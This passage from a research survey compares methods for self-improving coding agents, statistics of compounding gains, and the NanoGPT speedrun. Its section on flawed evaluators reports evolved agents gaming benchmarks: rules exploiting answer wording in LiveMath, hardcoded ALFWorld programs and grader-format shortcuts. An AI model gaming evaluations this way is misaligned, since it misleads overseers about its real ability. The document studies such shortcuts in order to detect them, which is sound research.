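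*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern. The researchers, several of whom had also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, ran both systems three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult set of software problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 88.3% and took 16 hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 86.7% and took 43 hours. The gap in scores is one task, about the same as the variation between runs of one system.

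In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The gains carried over to new tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested the final agent on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. This was about level with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, which scored 39.6% with the same base model.

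### Carrying changes across lineages

A search loses less by abandoning a promising lineage if that lineage's useful changes can move to another. Suppose version B's advantage over version A comes from a better editor. If A's descendants can learn to build the same editor, the search doesn't have to choose between A and B.

This is the idea behind Group-Evolving Agents, the system in which two parents share their code changes and task logs. Weng and colleagues choose the parents by multiplying each agent's score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of its four most similar agents. An agent that scores 40% with a novelty of 0.30 gets 0.22, while one that scores 50% with a novelty of 0.10 gets 0.16. The weaker agent ranks higher because it may have abilities the others lack.

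Group-Evolving Agents outscored the baseline, Weng and colleagues' version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, by 14 points on SWE-bench and by 20 points on Polyglot (88.3% versus 68.3%). The two cost about the same to run, roughly $13,000 on SWE-bench. Weng and colleagues traced nine important tool features and found eight in their best agent and five in the baseline's best. The baseline had also discovered the other four, but in branches that its best agent didn't descend from.

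Those four features are direct evidence that when lineages are kept separate, a useful change in one can fail to reach the others. Weng and colleagues also report that their best agent drew on 17 ancestors, compared with nine for the baseline's best. That is weaker evidence, because an agent that learns from two parents in each generation will have about twice as many ancestors whether or not the sharing helps.

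*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents but gives the parent more information before it edits itself. Sometimes the system shows the parent one failed task, as in earlier systems. At other times it shows the parent its own attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at a task alongside another lineage's attempt at the same task. The system tends to test agents on tasks that others have already failed, so that it can make these comparisons.

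Comparisons can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on six of its parts, one of which is faulty. An editor that sees only this failure and guesses has a one-in-six chance of picking the faulty part. If a second failed task shares just two of those parts, including the faulty one, the chance rises to one in two. This assumes the editor can tell which parts each task uses. In simulations where comparisons didn't improve the diagnosis, the Mendel Gödel Machine did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

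With real agents, the Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same version, and each had 200 tests and 24 edits. The Mendel Gödel Machine scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and 93.2% on Polyglot, compared with 77.9%. Liu and colleagues then removed each kind of comparison in turn.

| Comparisons available to the editor | Polyglot score |
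|---|---|
| Neither (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
| Across tasks only | 74.6% |
| Across lineages only | 79.7% |
| Both | 93.2% |

Neither comparison helped much alone, but together they added 15 points. The interaction is $93.2 - 74.6 - 79.7 + 77.9 = 16.8$, so nearly all of the benefit seems to depend on having both. It is unclear why two ways of diagnosing failures should depend on each other so strongly. Liu and colleagues say cost limited the number of independent runs, so the result may partly reflect one lucky run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also lacked the preference for tasks that other agents had failed.

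### Cheaper estimates, or none

Another approach is to spend less on judging each version. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, use a language model to compare the code of each new agent with that of up to ten strong existing ones. The model sees no benchmark tasks or results. Their system, SIFT, combines its preferences using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent a strength $\theta$ such that

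$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

SIFT chooses parents by their rank on this scale and their rank on the benchmark, and favours those it has chosen less often. It gives each new child its parent's score until the child's benchmark tests are done, so the search can build on the child at once.

Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. In a run with o3-mini as the task model, SIFT's best agent scored 35.1% on the full benchmark after 30 edits, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine after 80. Three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. But SIFT used newer models to edit and judge the agents, so better search may not explain the whole gain.

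Fu and colleagues also report a narrow lead for SIFT over the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 31.1% to 30.5%, but the scores come from different sets of tasks. Their stronger argument is that the Huxley-Gödel Machine samples tasks at random, so some versions look better simply because they got easier tasks. SIFT avoids this by testing agents on the same 50 tasks.

Comparing code takes little compute, but it still judges an agent as it is now. A judge might detect that a new editor will make later changes easier, or it might pick an already polished agent with little room to improve.

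Ren and colleagues remove benchmark tests from the search. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven improvements to one parent and implements each in a separate child. A language model then reads the children's code, selects the compatible changes, and combines them in a single new agent. Automatic checks confirm that the agent runs and can use its tools, but nothing measures how well it solves tasks.

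In one round, one child learned to report whether a command had failed, and another learned to read very long output. The combined agent could do both. A search that picked only one child would have lost the other's ability or had to develop it again later.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both editing and solving tasks. The scores are averages of three runs.

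| | First agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Tests during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |

The two Gödel machines selected agents by their scores on the SWE-bench Pro tasks and improved greatly on those tasks, but hardly at all on the other benchmarks. ELITE did nearly as well on SWE-bench Pro and better on the others. When Ren and colleagues instead kept the highest-scoring of the seven children in each round, the final agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but 62.0% on Polyglot. That was a single run, but it also suggests that selecting by score favours changes that suit the test tasks.

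ELITE's success doesn't show that a model can tell from a version's code how good its descendants will be. The system follows a single lineage, so it never has to choose between lineages. Good changes also seem to have been easy to find at first. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from their parent's 60.0%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. When almost any sensible edit helps, a search can do well without measuring the results. Skipping measurement would be riskier in a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where edits were nearly as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

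### Potential appears only after the search has paid for it

A version without children is the only member of its clade, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates that version's potential from its own success rate alone. In the opening example, the system would start with the same success rates as the greedy search, 50% for A and 40% for B. It might still try B because its draws are random, but it has no evidence that B's children would be better until it has made and tested some.

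A few children are rarely enough. Suppose children of B score 3 points higher on average than children of A, and scores vary as much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. For this difference to be twice its standard error, a search would need $n$ children from each parent, where

$$2 \times 7.2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 3.$$

That gives about 46 children each, or 92 in all, while a Huxley-Gödel Machine run with 800 tests produces only about 55 versions. A search of this size can detect large differences in potential, but it will often miss smaller ones that would matter over many generations.

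The amount of searching also affects how good a lineage looks. Suppose two versions have equal potential, and their children's scores vary with the same standard deviation of 7.2 points. If one has 20 children and the other has two, the best of the 20 will score about 9 points higher, on average, than the best of the two. Someone looking at the finished family tree could easily mistake the first version for the better stepping stone.

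Pooling results reduces this problem because an average doesn't automatically rise with the number of children. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs more tests on stronger versions, which can raise a clade's average. With equal testing, B's clade has a success rate of 48%. With 20 tests on B, 25 on the child that scores 48% and 100 on the child that scores 55%, the rate would be 52%, even with the same agents. The extra weight on the best child is deliberate, but it makes heavily tested clades hard to compare with others.

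These effects can reinforce each other. A lineage with good early results gets more edits and tests, and so more chances to produce a high score, while a neglected lineage's potential remains untested. The correlations between predicted and actual potential have the same weakness, because they come from trees in which the search had already selected which versions would have descendants.

One way to check predictions is to record them before the edits. In Zhou (2026), *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a language model chooses which earlier version to continue from and writes down both the improvement it expects and the result that would prove it wrong. Researchers could use these records to count how often the model was right, but would learn nothing about the versions it passed over.

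A fairer test would take 40 saved agents, chosen without regard to their scores, and have each produce six children. Researchers could then compare how well an agent's own score, a judge's ranking and the results of its first three children predict the results of the other three. At the prices Fu and colleagues report, making the 240 children and testing them on 50 Polyglot tasks each would cost about $1,500. This would measure potential only one generation ahead. Testing whether an early version leads to better agents ten generations later would require many complete searches from each starting point.

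## How can compounding be told from gains that only add up?

A successful lineage may contain changes that helped each other, or separate fixes that each added a little. To tell which, researchers compare what the changes achieve together with what they would have achieved independently. "Independently" can mean several things, which complicates the comparison.

### The verdict depends on the scale

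Suppose an agent solves 20% of its test problems. Change A or change B alone raises this to 40%, and the two together raise it to 60%. The interaction formula from the evolution experiments gives $60 - 40 - 40 + 20 = 0$, so the gains seem only to add up.

We could count failures instead. Each change alone cuts the failure rate by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. Two independent cuts of a quarter would leave $0.8 \times 0.75^2 = 45\%$ of the problems unsolved, for a score of 55%. The real score is higher, so by this measure the changes seem to help each other.

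A third option is to use odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Each change alone raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. Applying that factor twice gives odds of 1.78, or a score of 64%. The real score is lower, so on this scale the changes seem to reduce each other's benefit.

| Scale | Effect of each change alone | Expected score with both | Interaction at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
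| Percentage points | Adds 20 | 60% | None |
| Failure rate | Cuts it by a quarter | 55% | Positive |
| Odds | Multiplies them by 2.67 | 64% | Negative |
| Score as a ratio | Doubles it | 80% | Negative |

Results on individual tasks can help to choose between these answers. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks, and A and B each fix 20 of the 80 failures. If they fix entirely different tasks, the agent would solve 60 with both changes, without either change affecting the other. If each fixes a random quarter of the failures, about five tasks would be fixed by both, and the agent would solve about 55. The clearest sign of dependence is a task that the agent solves reliably with both changes but never with only one.

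Some interactions don't depend on the scale. The test-running tool in the example lowers the score from 20 to 18 when the agent lacks the instruction to keep revising, and raises it from 20 to 30 when the agent has it. Any scale on which better versions score higher shows a loss in the first case and a gain in the second.

Interactions are also noisy, because each estimate combines four scores. With 200 tasks and success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a single score and about 7 for the interaction. An apparent interaction of 10 points could easily be chance. Testing all four versions on the same tasks usually reduces the error.

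### Five tests

The three meanings of compounding call for different tests.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an early change from the final version | The final version relies on the change | Whether the change helped the system find later ones |
| Restart the search from before and after the change | The change made later gains more likely | Why it did so |
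| Add the same changes in a different order | How much each gain depends on what came before | Whether the search would have found them in that order |
| Save the improver at several stages and test each copy | The improver got better, and by how much each time | Which of its features made it better |
| Plot gain against total cost | Progress is getting cheaper or more expensive | Whether the system itself caused the trend |

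Removing changes one at a time can exaggerate how much each contributed. In the example, the two losses add up to 22 points, but the total gain was 10. The 12-point excess equals the interaction between the two changes.

The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are added. If the tool comes first, it gets −2 points and the instruction gets 12. If the instruction comes first, it gets 0 and the tool gets 10. Averaging the two orders gives each change its Shapley value, which is 4 points for the tool and 6 for the instruction, and these add up to the real gain of 10. Calculating it exactly means testing every combination of changes, and ten changes have 1,024. Some combinations may not run, because a later change edits code that an earlier one created.

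Restarting the search from different points, as Blount and colleagues did with *E. coli*, requires several runs from each point, because one run may do better than another by chance.

To test whether the rate of improvement is rising, researchers can save the improver at rounds 0, 20 and 40, give each version the same starting agent and budget, and measure the gains with imp@k. If the gains are 5, 7 and 9 points, the improver has kept getting better. If they are 5, 7 and 7, it got better by round 20 but not after that.

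A cost plot should include failed attempts, testing and any human work. Even then, progress may get cheaper because someone installed a better base model or bought faster chips.

### Why a rising curve isn't enough

A rising curve doesn't show that later gains depended on earlier ones, because ten unrelated fixes can raise a score as smoothly as ten connected ones. It is also weak evidence that gains multiply, because a straight line and a gentle exponential often fit a few noisy points about equally well. It doesn't show that the rate of improvement is rising either, because the horizontal axis usually counts rounds, and later rounds may take more time or compute.

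The shape of the curve can also mislead. If a system starts with a 5% success rate and doubles its odds of success every round, its scores are 5%, 10%, 17%, 30%, 46%, 63% and 77%. On a chart, progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although the odds doubled every round.

Wen and colleagues likewise warn in their survey that repeated optimisation alone doesn't establish recursive improvement, and they name interactions between updates as one of the field's main constraints.

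### How much of the progress in language models can separate changes explain?

Language model training is a useful case because researchers have improved the recipe many times and can still reproduce the old versions. They often measure progress by compute-equivalent gain. If a new recipe matches an old one's result with a tenth of the computation, the gain is 10×. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

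Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this figure by training small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and varying one part at a time. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave a 1.87× gain. A better optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training, gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and most other changes gave less.

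All the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, came to 7.9× at this small scale. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parts at a time raises the total to about 76×. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

#### Parts that fit together

Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, but the actual gain was 7.9×. For four changes made to Transformers since 2017, the prediction was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises that measured gain to 2.7×, which is still below the prediction.

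Gundlach and colleagues describe the gains as sub-multiplicative and compare them to improvements in cars. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer fit it. Swapping one part at a time would then make each part look more important than it was historically.

Removing the coding agent's two changes one at a time overstated their joint gain in the same way. The losses from removing each of two changes add up to more than the joint gain only if each change contributes more when the other is present. The same holds for speeds and efficiencies, except that their effects are multiplied rather than added. The mismatch may therefore be evidence that the parts depend on each other, even though the name "sub-multiplicative" suggests the opposite. Researchers could check by adding each modern part separately to the old recipe. If the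 parts mainly strengthen each other, these gains should multiply to less than the measured total.

#### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some changes are worth more when there is more computation. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and measured the loss $L$, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They fitted each type of network with

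$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. With these values, every tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

The researchers extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, the 2023 training budget implied by the trend among notable models. This gives the following breakdown:

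| Source of the gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Other changes | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

Gains that grow with scale therefore close most of the gap and leave a factor of 6.5. But the researchers' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the original estimate of 22,000×, so the remaining gap may not be real.

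If the extrapolation is roughly right, much of the apparent progress came from one change becoming more valuable as people spent more on computation. On a chart, this dependence between an algorithm and computing power can look like a steady stream of new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parts at a time. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers of the same era, because they remain twice as efficient throughout.

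They also point out that an algorithm could perform worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale. A search that tests only small models would discard it, just as a greedy search discards a low-scoring stepping stone.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a more detailed history. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record comes with its code, so later contributors can build on it. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

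The table shows some early records, from a copy of the competition's record list on Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* page.

| Change | Time before and after, in minutes | Minutes saved | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer architecture and a tuned learning rate | 45.0 → 31.4 | 13.6 | 30% |
| A new optimizer, Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 6.5 | 21% |
| Padded embeddings and further modernisation | 22.3 → 15.2 | 7.1 | 32% |
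| Shortcuts between layers and smaller tweaks | 10.8 → 8.2 | 2.6 | 24% |

The last of these gains saved less than a fifth as many minutes as the first, but the two are similar as shares of the time remaining.

Percentages work well for a change that cuts the number of training steps by a tenth, because it saves a tenth of the time however long each step takes. They are misleading for a change that removes a fixed delay. Removing a two-second delay saves 0.07% of a 45-minute run but 2.5% of an 80-second run, so the same fix looks over 30 times more valuable late in the competition, even though no earlier change made it work better. Near the frontier, a gain can therefore matter more than its size in seconds suggests. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes an automated system that cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or nearly 3%.

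METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Imported techniques gave a 6.7× speedup, adapted ones 3.0× and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6×, which multiply to roughly the full 31×. But these factors measure each change's speedup only at the time it was added, so they understate the contribution of changes that mainly helped later ones.

In one record, an AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Fixing this might be an example of such a change, because no new value for the setting could have helped before the fix.

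#### Measuring the rate

A 31× speedup in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the work by Gundlach and colleagues, spreads the gains over the period since GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year. The lower figure makes sense as a measure of how fast the field discovered these techniques, because METR found that most of the first 20 records came from importing or adapting existing ones, so contributors were catching up on several years of research in a few months.

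Later progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The faster pace may mean that improvements had become easier to find, or just that more people were looking. The record list doesn't show which, because it leaves out failed attempts and the work behind them.

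The competition can also fail to measure the main value of some improvements, because model size is fixed. *Measuring the dark energy* describes much of the work on data movement and parallel computing as enabling, since it lets researchers train models that would otherwise be impractical. In the speedrun, changes that did not reduce the number of calculations contributed only about 1.1× in total.

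### Can agents build on their own records?

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the record history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers:

$$\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}.$$

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9, the agent scores 50%. The 2025 agents averaged less than 20% without hints. The best result, 46%, came from an agent using o3-mini that received pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining each change.

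Zhao and colleagues then had this agent build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. It recovered about 60% of the second speedup when it started from the human code, so the starting version greatly affected what the agent could do next. Part of the reason may be that the hints described changes to the human code, which the agent's own code no longer matched. The result averages only three runs.

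#### Results in 2026

Newer agents do much better, although the most detailed results come from another track of the competition. That track counts training steps instead of time, and contributors may change only the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs. The best recipe needed 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on ideas people had published, and made no progress when the company required new ones.

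The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them test the recipe without each component in turn and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps because some components were harmful.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and by then the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

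The logs also contain several signs of interaction. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned and set a new record, because the rest of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two components behind its previous record after a new normalisation step made them useless. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made the recipe worse separately but better together. Such a pair has a positive interaction on any scale. But the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and Prime Intellect describes these cases without giving all four scores.

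Weaker models often rejected an idea permanently after one failed test. Stronger models took a failure to apply only to the current recipe, and tried the idea again after the recipe changed. Retesting is the better policy if changes interact, although it uses more tests.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best result after 24 hours and at the end of its run, so we can also roughly plot gain against time to see how quickly each model's results improved.

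| Model | Steps saved in the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (best run) | 165 | 75 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 days |

Progress slowed for all four models. The slowdown is somewhat exaggerated, because the company usually started several runs per model and continued the one that was ahead after a day. But that selection is unlikely to explain Fable 5's slowdown, which was more than sevenfold. Its later changes depended on earlier ones, but it still improved more slowly as the run went on.

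### The smallest convincing experiment

An enabling capability can make a particular later change more useful or help a system find and write later changes in general. These two effects need to be tested in separate experiments.

For the first, researchers need the four versions in the interaction formula. In the example with the test-running tool, 500 attempts at test problems per version would give the interaction a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the expected interaction of 12 points would be easy to detect. At $6 for 50 attempts, the price that Fu and colleagues reported for Polyglot, the whole test would cost about $240. The researchers should choose the pair of changes before the test and use problems that the search did not use. Otherwise, with many pairs in the log to choose from, they may pick one that scored well by chance.

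The second claim requires new edits. For an editing tool like node 24's in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a small version of the test suggested earlier would have three steps:

1. Take one saved agent and make two copies, which use the new and the old tool when they edit themselves. Give each copy instructions that suit its tool, so that neither fails because of a mismatch.
2. Have each copy write the same number of children, with the same base model, requests and budget.
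3. Give all the children the same tool for the benchmark, and test them on new problems. Count a broken child as no gain, because a search would discard it.

Both copies start with the same benchmark score, and their children use the same tool when tested, so any difference between the two groups of children must come from the edits. This also avoids most of the trouble with scales, because we compare two averages instead of calculating an interaction from four scores.

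The number of children depends on the size of the effect. If their scores have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $d$ points requires about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 7.2}{d}\right)^2$$

children from each copy. For a difference of 5 points, that is 33 each. At Polyglot prices, making and testing all 66 would cost about $400. Detecting half the difference would take four times as many.

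A positive result would show that the tool helps this agent write better child agents. Repeating the experiment with an agent from another lineage would show whether the tool is useful more widely or only suits the code it developed alongside.

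## What makes the gains stall or prove false?

Self-improving systems often stop improving after a few rounds, and some of their gains disappear when researchers test them again. Noisy scores and flawed evaluators can make a gain look larger than it is. Real gains can also run out because the scaffold can add little to the base model or because new changes interfere with old ones.

### Choosing the luckiest version

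Suppose a search produces 20 versions of an agent, and each has exactly a 50% chance of solving any task. On a test of 60 tasks, the standard error of a version's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}.$$

The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 versions will score about 62%. The best of 100 will score about 66%, even though none of them is better than the first. Real agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so their scores vary less when they repeat the same tasks. Rong He estimates a standard deviation of 3.3 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and at that level the best of 20 equally good versions would still score about 6 points above its true average.

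Fresh tasks correct this because the winner's luck on the first 60 doesn't carry over, so its expected score on new tasks is 50%. Repeating the original test is only a partial fix, since the winner may also have done well because those 60 tasks happened to suit it, and it would keep that advantage on every rerun. The new tasks stop being a fair check once someone uses them to choose a version, as Weco did with AIDE²'s hidden tests.

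In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much selection inflated the scores of small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a selection set. With 16 items in that set, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

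Noise also leads systems to accept harmful changes. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 5 points, and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 2.6 points in those cases.

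A version that gets a lucky score can also block progress. If it really solves 50% of tasks but scored 62%, a new version that really solves 58% will usually lose to it. Hu and Tang found signs of this problem, which they call lock-in. But drawing new items every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. Larger selection sets led to larger real gains on a question-sorting task, but not on maths.

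A search may be unable to recognise good changes even when they exist. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) generated 100 skills (written instructions for an agent) and tested each one 16 times on ten command-line tasks. Picking the best skill for each task raised the estimated success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. Most of that rise would have appeared even if all the skills were equally good, but about 3 percentage points came from real differences between them.

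On a second set of 100 skills, the selection rules of two published methods picked the better of two skills 48.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Language-model judges did no better. Zeng and colleagues conclude that identifying improvements is the bottleneck, rather than proposing them. But the real differences between the skills were small, which suggests that proposals matter too, since larger improvements would be easier to detect.

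The same noise makes it hard to tell which method of self-improvement is best. Across 171 published results, the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, but only six of those results averaged more than one run of the search. Reliably detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 to 23 runs of each method, depending on the benchmark.

### Changes that exploit a flawed evaluator

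More testing reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the evaluator rewards the wrong thing. A change that exploits a flaw in the evaluator raises the score every time, so the search keeps it and every descendant inherits it. The flaw can therefore misdirect the whole lineage, rather than spoil one answer as an imperfect selector within a task can. In a side study with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues saw changes that raised the score without raising ability.

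*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. The option with this wording was always the right answer. Three different systems for evolving scaffolds each found the pattern and wrote a rule for choosing that option.

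Testing on new questions didn't expose the shortcut, because many of them contained the same option. One evolved agent, built on a very small model, correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

In a simulated household called ALFWorld, the scaffolds for the two smallest models turned into fixed programs that never called the language model. These programs solved every task in the search set, but they relied on lists of likely object locations and the exact wording of the instructions, so they would be of little use elsewhere.

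Ding and colleagues separate shortcuts from more useful changes by testing two extra versions of the agent. One is the original agent with as much computation as the evolved agent uses, and the other is the evolved agent with its known shortcuts disabled. Suppose the original agent scores 40%, or 45% with the extra computation, and the evolved agent scores 70%, or 50% without its shortcuts. Of the 30-point gain, 20 points come from shortcuts, 5 from extra computation, and at most 5 from changes that might work more widely. A language model looks for the shortcuts and a person checks its findings, so gains from any shortcuts they miss are wrongly counted in those last 5 points.

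Across 21 settings with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. Shortcuts explained nearly all of the gain in most ALFWorld settings. They explained little of it on SWE-bench Verified, but two of the five evolved agents with significant gains there still did worse than the original agent on held-out tasks. Using a separate validation set to choose the final version improved held-out scores in 10 of 16 settings and lowered them in 6.

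A one-sentence rule can produce a large gain. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above 3 points. In each case, they gave the original agent only the rule that seemed most responsible, which recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule typically either made the agent's answers match the only format the grader accepted or exploited differences between the benchmark version used and the official one. The format problem also inflated the paper-review gains in *Hyperagents*. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations that allowed shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

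### How much a fixed base model leaves to gain

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), an agent edited its own code for 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The highest-rated version so far made each edit. Half of the rating was based on test scores and the rest on cost and speed.

| Benchmark | Start | After 15 rounds | Best round |
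|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 17% | 51% | 53% |
| Editing files | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Finding where code defines a name | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65% | 71% | 71% |

Robeyns and colleagues' first agent could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote itself better editing tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. In round 9 it added a tool for finding definitions, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47%. The score was back at 27% in round 13 and reached 53% in round 14, so a rise in any one round is weak evidence that a change helped. Each task also had a five-minute limit, and the researchers say that much of the early gain came from faster editing.

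A second run, on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, produced little improvement. The agent could pass these questions to o3-mini, which scored 87% and 79% on the two sets by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning.

A scaffold can also add little when a task is far beyond the model. Zhou evolved scaffolds for text-based games while keeping DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed. Progress rose by 15 to 39 points in four moderately difficult games but not in NetHack, which is much harder. The model may have been too weak for NetHack, but the game also gave too little feedback to tell good changes from bad ones.

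Even so, new tools can extend what a fixed model can do, as the reusable diagnostic script did in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*.

A scaffold often adds less when the model is stronger. *HarnessX* (2026) reports the largest gains for weaker, smaller models. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a web agent using GPT-5-mini did better without a memory than earlier agents had done with one. Adding a self-improving memory also made results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 cases, because what the agent stores depends on how its earlier tasks happened to go.

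Gains depend on the task as well as the model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They used 10 more tasks to choose the best scaffolds and tested those on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. A simple scaffold may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

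The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. With a fixed scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100. When it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played, it scored 77.5 with the same number of moves. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Rewriting only the memory gave each model less than half of the gain, so the new skills and tools mattered too.

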